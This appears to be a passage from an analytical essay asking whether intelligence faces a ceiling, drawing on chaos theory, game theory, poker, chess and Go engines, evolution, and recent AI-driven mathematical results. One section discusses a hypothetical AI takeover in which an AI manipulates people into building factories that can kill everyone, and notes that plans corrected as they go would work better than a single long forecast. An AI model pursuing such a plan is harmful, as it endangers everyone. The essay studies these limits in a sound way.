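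An agent can also choose plans that don't depend on the unpredictable details. Heninger describes how professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, so that it spends little time in the chaotic parts of the table. In the formula, $g$ is small along this route.

Other plans depend only on averages. An insurer doesn't need to know which houses will flood next year, only roughly how many. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might predict them better than people do. But they warn that the statistics may change unpredictably, or that a system may settle into one of several quite different patterns depending on how it starts. Either could lead an insurer to misprice all its policies at once.

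### Does the argument prove too much?

Chaos affects people as much as machines. If it kept a superintelligence from achieving much, it should also have kept people from building aircraft or developing vaccines. Heninger anticipates a version of this objection, asking how some people can be much better at pinball than others if nobody can predict the ball. The answer is that good players avoid the chaos, and the ceiling limits what they can do in the chaotic parts of the table.

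This answer is right, but it undermines the same essay's stronger claim that nobody can plan a consistently good strategy without predicting what will happen. Professional players have a consistently good strategy that doesn't require predicting 12 bounces. Heninger's calculation gives a limit on how far ahead a ball's path among three disks can be predicted, but it doesn't establish the highest possible pinball score or how close the best players are to it.

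Heninger and Johnson make the more careful claim that chaos puts ceilings on "some particular abilities". This seems correct, and it matters for any task that consists of making a long, precise forecast. To show that humans are near the ceiling for achieving things in general, someone would also have to show that people already use nearly everything predictable in the world. Past estimates of what can be learned give little confidence in such a claim. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall one estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about $10^{30}$ years of data, but AI models now do it well with about 40 years.

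Chaos rules out some plans that people have imagined for a superintelligence. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI says something to one person, who then uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with factories able to kill everyone. The AI would have to predict every step in advance, and chaos would almost certainly make at least one of those predictions wrong.

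But an AI could pursue the same goal with a plan that it corrects as it goes. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with an independent 90% chance of working. If the agent has to set everything in motion at the start, it succeeds about 12% of the time. With no better foresight, it succeeds about 82% of the time if it can see when a step has failed and retry it once with the same odds.

Feedback helps only if the agent notices errors while it can still correct them. Chaos is therefore a serious obstacle to plans that allow only one attempt, or that include a period longer than the agent's prediction horizon when it can't observe or act. It is much less of an obstacle to someone building a company over ten years who can change course every week.

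## Rivals and inventions change the environment

In many contests, an agent's main obstacle is other agents, who respond to whatever it does, but the ceiling argument usually treats the environment as fixed. A company that changes course every week, for example, has competitors who can do the same. Occasionally, someone also invents a way to do something that neither side could do before.

### Play that nobody can beat

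Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1 point, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores 0. A player who picks each move at random with equal probability wins a third of the time, ties a third and loses a third, whatever the opponent plays. The player therefore breaks even on average against any opponent, however intelligent.

If the player shows rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.1 points a round. Always playing rock gains nothing and always playing scissors loses 0.1, so paper is the best reply. The player's *exploitability* is 0.1, the average amount they lose per round, beyond the value of the game, to an opponent who plays the best reply.

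John von Neumann proved in 1928 that safe play like this exists in a large class of games. As MathWorld's *Minimax Theorem* states it,

$$\max_x \min_y x^T A y = \min_y \max_x x^T A y = v$$

Here $A$ is the table of payoffs to the first player, and $x$ and $y$ are *mixed strategies*, which give each move a probability. The left side is the highest average payoff the first player can guarantee, whatever the second player does. The middle is the lowest average payoff to which the second player can limit the first. The two are equal, and this amount, $v$, is the *value* of the game. Theorem of the Day's *Von Neumann's Minimax Theorem* lists the conditions: two players, a finite list of strategies for each, and a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss.

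A game's value doesn't have to be zero. In a game adapted from Theorem of the Day, Alice and Bob each show a red or a blue card. If the colours match, Bob pays Alice 4. If Alice shows red and Bob blue, she pays him 6, and if she shows blue and he shows red, she pays him 2. The game is fair if both choose by coin toss. But if Alice chooses at random and shows red three times in eight, she gains 0.25 a round on average whatever Bob does. Bob can likewise hold her to that by showing red five times in eight.

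So in contests that meet von Neumann's conditions, even a far better player's average winnings above the value of the game can't exceed the rival's exploitability. That limit depends on how the rival plays.

A player who chooses at random can't be exploited, but also wins nothing from an opponent who plays rock too often. Winning that 0.1 requires playing more paper, and a player who always plays paper loses a full point a round to anyone who switches to scissors. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker program to avoid much of this trade-off. It uses earlier hands to exploit weak opponents, including kinds that were not in its training, and it did no worse than before against opponents who play an equilibrium strategy.

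### Poker, nearly solved

People have found nearly unexploitable strategies for games much larger than rock-paper-scissors. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes Cepheus, a program first announced in 2015. It plays a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, in which a player may face any of $3.19 \times 10^{14}$ decisions.

Cepheus learned by playing against itself. For every decision, it kept a running total, called regret, of how much better each action would have done than what it actually did. It then chose actions in proportion to their regret. Whenever a total fell below zero, the program reset it to zero, so an action with a bad record could be chosen again as soon as it proved useful. The calculation took 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores.

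The resulting strategy can lose at most 0.986 thousandths of a big blind, the standard unit of stakes, per game on average. Bowling and colleagues imagine an opponent who plays the perfect reply to it for 12 hours a day, 200 hands an hour, for 70 years. Luck matters so much in poker that after those 61 million hands, this opponent would still have about a 6% chance of being behind.

The table compares some earlier programs, in thousandths of a big blind per game.

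| Program | Most that a perfect reply could win | What Cepheus won |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |

Cepheus won only a fraction of what was available because it plays safely and doesn't look for an opponent's weaknesses. A suitable opponent could have taken ten or twenty times as much from some of the programs as Cepheus did. Yet the best programs had beaten each other by only tiny margins, and Polaris narrowly beat human professionals in 2008. A close match between strong players is therefore poor evidence that either is near the ceiling.

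People were even further away. Visitors to a website played more than 3.5 million games against Cepheus, and it won 87 thousandths of a big blind per game from the best fifth of the regular players. These visitors weren't necessarily professionals, but professionals commonly aim to win 50 thousandths per game against a weaker opponent. As dealer, Cepheus almost never makes the final allowed raise in the first round of betting, even with two aces, while some strong players do so with many hands.

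Poker therefore provides a real example of the defender that the ceiling argument requires, one from whom no superior intelligence could win a meaningful amount. But that defender is a computer program that took 900 core-years to compute.

### Where the guarantee fails

Von Neumann's theorem assumes that both players know every available move. Suppose one rock-paper-scissors player discovers a fourth move, the well. The well beats rock and scissors, which fall into it, but loses to paper, which covers it. The other player doesn't know about the well and keeps choosing the three old moves at random.

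| The defender | Average loss per round to the best play |
|---|---|
| Doesn't know about the well | 1/3 |
| Knows about it but can't play it | 1/9 |
| Can play it too | 0 |

A strategy that was safe before the well was invented now loses a third of a point a round. Once the defender learns about the well, they can cut the loss to a ninth of a point by playing rock three times in nine, paper four times and scissors twice, but they can't break even without the well themselves. Two-thirds of the inventor's advantage therefore came from surprise, which a watchful defender can quickly remove, and the rest lasts until the defender gets the well too.

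Game theorists have studied this problem formally. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2007) gives an example in which a player would choose differently if she knew what her rival was going to do, but she can't conceive of the rival's move. *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2007) notes that in large games people may not know about all the other players. Both papers replace the usual equilibrium with one in which each player does as well as possible in the game they believe they are playing. This describes how unaware players would behave, but it doesn't protect them from moves they don't know about. The first paper also covers the case where a player suspects that the rival has moves she doesn't know about.

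The guarantee is also much weaker when a game isn't zero-sum. If two people must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, each can guarantee themselves only zero. A better negotiator might take $90 every time, even if the other person makes no mistake by the standard of von Neumann's theorem.

In games with three or more players, a player can lose even by following an equilibrium strategy. Facebook AI and Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be far from the others. With three players, standing at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock is an equilibrium, and so is standing at 1, 5 and 9. If one player works out the first equilibrium and goes to 12, while another works out the second and goes to 1, they end up close together and both do badly.

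### Hide-and-seek

Rivals can also make a simple world harder. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room with walls, boxes and ramps. Agents could move objects and lock them in place. At each moment, the hiders gained a point if they were all out of sight and lost one otherwise. The seekers received the opposite score. The agents received no reward for touching the boxes or ramps.

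| Games played so far | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb in |
| About 110 million | Hiders first lock the ramps far away |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

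Baker and colleagues had expected locking the ramps to be the last stage, so the ride on the box surprised them. It works because of a quirk of the simulation that nobody had thought of as a move: an agent standing on a box can push itself along and take the box with it. The walls, boxes and ramps stayed the same, but each team's best strategy kept changing because the other team kept learning. An observer who measured headroom after 110 million games would have found hiders who seemed to have solved the problem.

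The process doesn't always continue. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that in an early version the room had no outer boundary. The hiders picked up a wall and ran away with it forever, so they always won and the seekers had nothing useful to learn until the designers fixed this. Baker and colleagues also concede that the strategy space is "inherently bounded" and that a seventh stage is unlikely without changes to the room. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) argues more generally that competition can in theory keep producing innovations, limited only by what the environment allows and what the agents can learn.

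Competition between programs shows a similar slowing. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. Each new program had to fight all the earlier champions, which produced 77% fewer cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A than fighting only the latest champion. Over successive rounds, the programs did better against human-written opponents they had not faced before. But the programs from 96 separate runs also grew more alike in behaviour, and changed less from round to round. Some of the slowing comes from the set-up, since one new opponent matters less when there are already nine. The similarity between separate runs is harder to explain that way, and suggests that Core War has a good general strategy that many runs approach.

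How long it takes to find a new move depends heavily on the agent looking for it. *AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) repeated hide-and-seek with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI. The model received only rendered video and wrote notes for its successors between rounds of five games. Hiders built shelters by the fourth round, and seekers used ramps by the tenth, after about 50 games compared with 100 million for the 2019 agents. Chi and colleagues warn against treating this ratio as a measure of efficiency, because the 2019 agents started with no knowledge, while Astra's training had already taught it what a ramp is for. Its training data may well have included accounts of the 2019 experiment too. Still, a rival with that much knowledge has a large head start in a new contest.

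### When everyone else is informed too

In a market, competition limits how much anyone can earn by knowing more. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) gives the standard model. Traders can buy a risky asset whose return has two parts, one that anyone can learn by paying $c$ and one that nobody can learn. Informed traders buy when the news is good, which pushes up the price. Uninformed traders infer some of the news from the price, but not all of it, because the price also moves when the supply of the asset changes at random.

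As more traders pay for the information, the price reveals more of it, and there are fewer uninformed traders left to profit from. People keep paying until being informed is worth exactly what it costs. At that point the share of the information's variance that the price fails to reveal is

$$\frac{e^{2ac}-1}{n}$$

where $a$ is the traders' aversion to risk and $n$ is the variance of the learnable part divided by that of the unlearnable part. If the two parts vary equally and $ac = 0.05$, the price hides about 10.5% of the information. Halving the cost reduces this to about 5.1%.

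The price can't reveal all information, because then nobody would pay for information and the price would have none to reveal. So some reward for knowing more always remains, but in this model it only covers the cost of finding out.

This supports the ceiling argument when everyone can buy the same knowledge at the same price. If all traders had cheap AI analysts, each might have almost no advantage. But the model also implies that the gain from being informed is largest when few others are, so a trader who alone could work something out would benefit, at least until their own trades moved the price. The model also covers only profits from trading, so it leaves out the gains from using knowledge in other ways, such as making a better battery.

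### An air conditioner in 1517

Inventions raise the ceiling by adding to what an agent can do, as fitting a brake did for Ashby's wheel. In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in 1517. The machine compresses a gas, which heats it, releases the heat outdoors, and then lets the gas expand, which cools it. Someone in 1517 wouldn't know that pressure and temperature are related, so they could study every pipe in the drawing and still not recognise it as a way to cool a house.

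Suppose that person had listed every known method of cooling, such as thick walls, shade, wet cloth and mountain ice, and worked out the best possible use of them. The answer would have been a true ceiling for those methods but a very poor guide to how cool a house can get. If we instead count every possible movement of human hands as an available action, the ceiling was already high in 1517, and people were far below it without knowing. Either way, someone who compares human results with the best known method will tend to underestimate how much they could improve.

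But physics limits every invention, including those nobody has thought of. When it is 35°C outside, a machine keeping a room at 20°C can remove at most about 19.5 units of heat for each unit of work, a limit set by the two temperatures alone. Real air conditioners typically remove three to five. Large electric motors already turn more than 95% of their power into motion, so even the best engineer could raise their efficiency by less than five percentage points.

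Resources also limit how fast an invention helps. A genius in 1517 who understood the principle would still have needed airtight pumps, a suitable fluid and a source of power, and would probably have died before getting all three.

These are good reasons to think the set of useful actions is finite. But the ceiling argument also depends on today's best results being close to the physical limit, which is true of the motor but not of the air conditioner.

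### Why human brains stopped growing

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996) that the function of cognition is to help an agent deal with environmental complexity. If so, an animal gains from a better brain only when its surroundings vary in ways that matter to it and that it can detect. Suppose an animal has to grow a thick or a thin coat before each winter, and 70% of winters are cold. An animal that always grows a thick coat makes the right choice 70% of the time. Using the autumn weather to predict the winter is worthwhile only if it leads to the right choice more often than that, and by enough to justify the brain needed to do it. If 99% of winters are cold, hardly any sign in the weather is accurate enough to help.

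Human ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years and then stopped growing. This would be direct evidence for a low ceiling if they stopped because further intelligence was no longer useful, but evidence about biology if they stopped because larger brains put too much strain on the body.

Brains certainly use a lot of energy. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the brain makes up 2% of body weight but uses 20% of the energy a person spends at rest, or 65% in a newborn. Doubling the width of a nerve fibre doubles its energy use but speeds up its signals by only about 40%. Fibres can't get much thinner either, because below about 150 to 200 nanometres they start firing at random. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin expects a "law of diminishing returns" for bigger brains, meaning that intelligence gets harder to produce, not less useful.

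Brains grew bigger when each neuron needed fewer resources. In most mammals, neurons get larger as the brain grows, but in primates they mostly stay small. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms, compared with 1.4 for a person. Primates grew more neurons rather than keeping the same number in a smaller head, which suggests that extra intelligence was still useful.

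The stopping point itself is weak evidence for a low ceiling. Natural selection favours a larger brain as long as the benefit of a little more exceeds its cost, and stops when the two are equal. If brains stopped growing for this reason, a little more intelligence was still worth a considerable amount of food and risk in childbirth. A machine that avoids those costs could go further before more intelligence stopped being worthwhile. (The benefit here is surviving children. A talent for quantum mechanics would have been of little use to a hunter-gatherer.)

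Miles argues instead, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, that natural selection stopped acting on intelligence after language and culture let people live in huge groups held together by shared ideas. Miles concludes that nothing in the universe can naturally evolve to be smarter than people. This explanation requires that more intelligent people stopped having more surviving children, which the essay doesn't show. A weaker version is more plausible. Once someone has invented the bow, the neighbours can copy it, so the inventor's family gets only a small part of the benefit. Selection for intelligence could then fade even as intelligence became more valuable to the group.

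Whatever stopped human brains from growing, engineers aren't limited to making small changes to an existing animal. Yudkowsky points out that evolution never produced steel bones or wheels for legs, though people build skyscrapers and cars. Scientific American warned that once transistors shrank to about 10 nanometres, a single stray atom of boron could make them unreliable. Chipmakers changed the transistor's shape so it needed far less boron.

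## Games and mathematics, where the ceiling can be measured

Board games like chess have complete rules and both players see everything, so the ceiling on play depends only on the game. People have worked out that ceiling exactly for a few games. Some questions in mathematics also have a provable best answer. In these cases we can check how far below the ceiling people were, which we can't do for something like running a company.

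### Checkers

In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The game has about 5 × 10^20 positions, and their computers had worked on the proof, with breaks, since 1989. The computers worked backwards from the end, recording the result of every position with ten pieces or fewer, and forwards from the start until the two searches met. The resulting program can't lose, so no future player can do better than draw against it.

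The best human player, Marion Tinsley, was already close to that standard. He lost only a handful of games in about forty years, and in 1992 he beat Schaeffer's program Chinook by four wins to two, with 33 draws. Checkers therefore illustrates the ceiling argument well, because its champion had almost no room to improve after generations of study, even though the game has an enormous number of positions.

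However, a game's size is a poor guide to how much room players have to improve. The form of poker that Cepheus plays has far fewer possible decisions than checkers has positions, yet strong human players were still well short of perfect play.

### Chess ratings

Nobody has solved chess, but the Elo rating system compares players with each other. If one player's rating is $D$ points higher than another's, the first player's expected score is

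$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points means 91%.

Stafford reports in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that Garry Kasparov was rated 2795 when he lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882 is the highest any human has reached, and the best engines are now above 3600. The human record has risen by less than 90 points since Kasparov's defeat, and the best engines are now more than 700 points above it. Under the rating formula, a player with a 700-point advantage is expected to score 98% of the points.

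That figure is rough, because a rating only predicts results against other players in the same pool. Engines and people have separate rating pools and rarely play each other, so the two scales may no longer match.

Chess engines may be near the ceiling when they play each other. Most experts believe that perfect chess ends in a draw, and top engines draw so often that organisers start their games from openings that favour one side. Sadler's *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal* describes a championship match in which Stockfish beat its rival Leela by 53 to 47, with 78 of the 100 games drawn. The share of draws fell from 86% in the first 70 games to 60% in the last 30, where the organisers had put the most lopsided openings. Sadler reports that in the previous season's match Stockfish won 18 games, lost 9 and drew 73.

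These matches are several years old, and engines have improved since. As the early poker programs showed, close results between strong players don't prove that either is nearly perfect. But if two engines nearly always draw from a balanced position, a better engine can gain little against them from there.

### Perfect play in Hex

Nobody knows how much computing power perfect play in chess would take, but Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured it for small versions of Hex. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. The rules are the same on any size of board, so Jones could make the game harder just by enlarging the board.

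Jones trained programs on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns by playing against itself. The network suggests promising moves, a search explores them, and the network learns from the stronger play that results. On each board, programs with very little training played no better than random. Beyond that point, every tenfold increase in computing power added about 500 Elo points until play was perfect.

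Each extra row and column multiplied the computing power needed for perfect play by about seven. A 9×9 board therefore needs roughly 120,000 times as much as a 3×3 board. If the pattern continues, the 11×11 board that many people use would need about 49 times as much as the 9×9 board.

On every board, doubling the computing power added about 150 points, enough for an expected score of 70% against the previous version. This held whether the programs were weak or almost perfect, so the steady rise alone didn't show how close the ceiling was. Jones also found that ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search during the game.

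According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found that programs for two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago, also improved predictably as their networks grew larger.

### Giving away pieces

Odds games, in which the stronger side starts with fewer pieces, test more directly how far engines are ahead of people. Since 2024, developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's ideas, have run versions that play without a knight, a rook or the queen. Between two equally good masters, an extra knight is normally enough to win.

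| Human side | Rating or rank | Engine's handicap | Time for each player | Score, human to engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | Elite grandmaster | Knight | Fast, partly 3 min + 2 s a move | 7–3 |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Almost the same as Navara | Knight | Fast, partly 3 min + 2 s | 4.5–9.5 |
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 2473 | Knight | 60 min + 30 s | 4.5–3.5 |
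| Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | World no. 2 | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | 0.5–8.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | World no. 2 | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | 2–14 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | World no. 2 | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | 4.5–9.5 |
| Top-50 grandmasters, 2025 | Average 2714 | Rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 14.5–44.5 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | Average 2166 | Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 9–22 |
| Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | Over 2700 in blitz | Queen for a knight | 3 min + 1 s | 20–14 |

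Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives the first two results and credits the improvement to a neural network trained specially for odds games. For the result of Benjamin's match, Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the project. Benjamin won the first two games. After three games, the organisers let the engine search 30,000 positions a move instead of 20,000, and it won one of the remaining five and drew the rest. At the higher limit, it still took only about a second and a half per move.

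Nakamura's 2–14 loss (McShane, 2025, *Man and machine*) was a good result, because other players in the world's top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a win (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). He later lost again with the advantage of a rook, even though he also had the first move in eight of the 14 games (Kaufman, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*).

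A strong player who always replied perfectly would almost certainly win every game against an engine that starts without a knight. The engine's ceiling against a perfect opponent is therefore probably zero, and it gets good results only because people make mistakes. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this to exploiting a predictable opponent at rock-paper-scissors. Sadler thinks keeping the position tense matters much more in these games than playing the best moves, and the engine may even sacrifice a few more pawns to do so.

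This may also explain why Leela improved so much at knight odds within a year. An engine that can hardly improve its results against other engines may still have a lot of room to improve against people.

The Jerusalem event gave people time to think and offered prize money so they would take it seriously. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that nobody won at rook odds with a Stockfish accuracy below 97%, and that some players lost with 90–92%. From these results, it estimates that a fair match at slow time limits would need a human rated about 2400 with an extra rook, or about 2600 with an extra knight.

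Extra thinking time makes human players much stronger. Over a 60-move game, 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move is 24 times as long as three minutes plus two seconds a move. Conventional estimates put the gain at about 500 Elo points, or about 110 for each doubling of thinking time. The odds games suggest about 600, but this compares grandmasters at fast chess with much weaker players at slow chess. Counting only the titled players in Jerusalem gives about 490.

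Better play also can't overcome every disadvantage. In January 2025, the version of Leela that plays without a queen was scoring 81% against some of the strongest online players when each side had one minute for the whole game. With one extra second per move, the best humans could come out ahead. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes the challenge that Xiong won. None of the other grandmasters who tried came close to an even score, but Leela's developers expected its results to get worse with every extra minute.

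In Go, a weaker player can get a head start by placing extra stones on the board. In January 2018, Tencent's program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, a two-stone start and won. This was only one game, but two stones is a large handicap between top players.

Yet Go programs have had serious weaknesses. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat a top program in 14 of 15 games with no handicap. He slowly surrounded one of the program's groups while drawing its moves to other parts of the board, a method that researchers had found by training another program to beat it. A program that is far better than the best humans can therefore still lose to an amateur who knows its weaknesses.

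### Felten's argument and Gwern's reply

One version of the ceiling argument comes from the theory of computational complexity, which studies how the cost of solving a problem grows with its size. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking $n$ moves ahead (counting both players' moves) means examining about $30^n$ lines of play. With computing power $C$, a simple search can therefore see only about

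$$n = \frac{\log C}{\log 30}$$

moves ahead. A million times as much computing power adds just four.

The computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to make a similar point on Princeton CITP's blog in January 2018. The ratings of the best programs had risen in an almost straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the performance of algorithms both grew exponentially. Felten asked what would happen if designing intelligent machines followed the same pattern. If the rate of improvement were proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence at time $T$ would grow like $T\log T$, barely faster than a straight line.

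This conclusion is about how hard intelligence is to produce. But the same relationship could also limit what intelligence achieves, if most useful tasks need an exponential search. The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, lays out that argument as a chain of premises:

1. Most tasks that matter are computationally hard.
2. Anyone can solve hard tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
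4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

Gwern thinks that most of these premises are false or doubtful. For example, "hard" usually describes how much computation an exact answer takes in the worst case, and an approximate answer may take far less. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list, is a standard example of a hard problem. Yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible.

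Complexity theory also ignores constant factors. Two agents may both need exponentially more computation as a problem grows, but one could have faster hardware, better-written programs and a thousand times as many processors. An agent may also be able to change the problem. A warehouse robot with poor vision can navigate well if someone puts barcodes on the floor.

The route example helps Gwern less than it seems to. It shows that good answers to hard problems can be found, but there is almost nothing left to gain, since even an infinitely intelligent planner could shorten that route by less than one part in 2,000. If many practical problems are like this, the ceiling argument could be right for almost the opposite reason, that ordinary methods already get close to the best answer.

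Chess supports Felten's claim about the slope, since ratings have risen steadily while computing power has multiplied. But Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a player who gains 400 points has ten times the ratio of points won to points lost against a given opponent. By that measure of strength, ten times as much computing power made a program about 18 times as strong in Jones's Hex experiments. By the conventional estimate, thinking for 24 times as long also makes a human chess player about 18 times as strong.

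| Extra effort | Gain in Elo | Gain in strength |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the computing power in Hex | About 500 | About 18-fold |
| 24 times the thinking time in human chess | About 500 | About 18-fold |

Measured by strength, then, the gains are roughly proportional to the effort, or better. But a player who is paid by the point can gain at most 2% more after reaching an expected score of 98%, however much stronger they become. (Whether such gains can decide a contest is a separate question.)

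Better algorithms can also reduce the computation needed to look ahead. A standard method called alpha-beta pruning skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. At its best, it lets a program look about twice as far ahead with the same computing power, so a million-fold increase in computing power adds eight moves instead of four. Neural networks help by judging a position without following every line to the end. These improvements don't remove the exponential growth, but they allow two players on identical computers to differ greatly in strength.

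Gwern's strongest evidence is that machines beat people at chess and Go even though both games are computationally hard. Gwern quotes the technologist Nathan Myhrvold, who argued that people who work on hard problems need never fear running out of work, because some mathematical problems are too complicated for computers. Gwern notes that chess and Go are hard in the same way. Machines have since beaten people at mathematics too.

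### Two ceilings reached

One 2026 result settled how fast anyone can multiply two square matrices, which are $n \times n$ tables of numbers. The ordinary method takes about $n^3$ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about $n^{2.81}$, and by 2024 later work had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. The exponent can't be less than 2, because the answer has $n^2$ entries, and many researchers thought the true value was 2.

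On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already published the first part, a proof that 9/4 is achievable, in October. Several mathematicians then re-proved that part in other ways. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm.

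Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam also showed that this kind of argument can't give anything lower than 9/4. A completely different approach might still have done better, but November's proof ruled this out. It shows that any faster algorithm could be used repeatedly to shrink certain networks that check whether a list contains duplicates, until they were smaller than another theorem allows.

The table shows roughly how many operations each exponent implies if constant factors are ignored.

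| Exponent | $n = 10{,}000$ | $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (ordinary method) | 10^12 | 10^18 |
| 2.81 (Strassen, 1969) | 1.7 × 10^11 | 7 × 10^16 |
| 2.371 (best in 2024) | 3 × 10^9 | 1.7 × 10^14 |
| 2.25 (the ceiling) | 10^9 | 3 × 10^13 |
| 2 (what many expected) | 10^8 | 10^12 |

On this measure, human mathematicians had come within a factor of about three of the ceiling for matrices with 10,000 rows and about five for matrices with a million rows, and no future intelligence can improve the exponent.

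Constant factors matter a great deal in practice, though, and the new method is not practical. The November paper also proves that multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions. For matrices with 10,000 rows, this is about 500 million, compared with a trillion for the ordinary method, so no general method can improve on the ordinary one by more than a factor of 2,000. The true minimum may be much higher than the formula gives. For 2×2 matrices, the formula gives a minimum of three multiplications, but the true minimum is seven.

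In the same week, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song reached the ceiling on another old problem. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the smallest total weight, where a link's weight might be the length of cable needed to join two towns. They gave an algorithm that always finds one in *linear* time, meaning its running time grows in proportion to the number of links. Any algorithm has to look at every link in case it is the one with the lowest weight, so no algorithm's running time can grow more slowly. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who discussed the result on his blog that month, quoted their statement that AI had generated the main ideas.

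This problem had very little room left for improvement. By 2000 Bernard Chazelle had an algorithm whose running time was linear except for a factor that grows without limit, but so slowly that it stays below five for any network anyone could build. Other researchers had already found an algorithm in 1995 that makes random choices and takes linear time on average. The remaining gap hardly mattered in practice, but closing it took more than two decades. How hard a ceiling is to reach can therefore be a poor guide to the benefit of reaching it.

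### How far mathematicians were from the ceiling

We can't infer much about mathematics as a whole from a few ceilings. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. The most famous of the 32 is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved it in November 2026 with the company's internal Claude models.

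Mathematicians cared about these problems and often spent years on them, so the results are strong evidence that people were well below the ceiling. AI did more than search for counterexamples that people had overlooked. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

The axioms and most of the relevant theorems were already available to everyone, and the solutions required no new instruments or measurements. The limits that data and chaos impose in other fields hardly apply in mathematics, so it is an unusually clean test of reasoning but a doubtful guide to medicine or politics.

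The list is biased because it leaves out problems that people had already solved. The count therefore doesn't measure how much better AI is at mathematics in general, though it does set a minimum for the headroom above human mathematicians. Some of the problems may also have been close to a solution, and people helped with some of the AI results.

OpenAI's release of hundreds of papers in October gives a better idea of the success rate. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and published results on 372 of them. The model solved 63% of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27%. The roughly 230 complete solutions are about 6% of the problems posed. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computing for each result cost between $100 and $1,000.

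The model solved 6% of the problems it tried, which is remarkable because they had defeated everyone else. But a more capable system could do much better still, unless the remaining problems have no solution that anyone could find.

The value of these results is harder to measure. In August 2026, before most of them appeared, METR's *Q* (2026) found it likely that AI had sped up mathematical discovery but could not determine by how much. It used a crude measure, the number of problems solved from well-known lists such as the one David Hilbert drew up in 1900.

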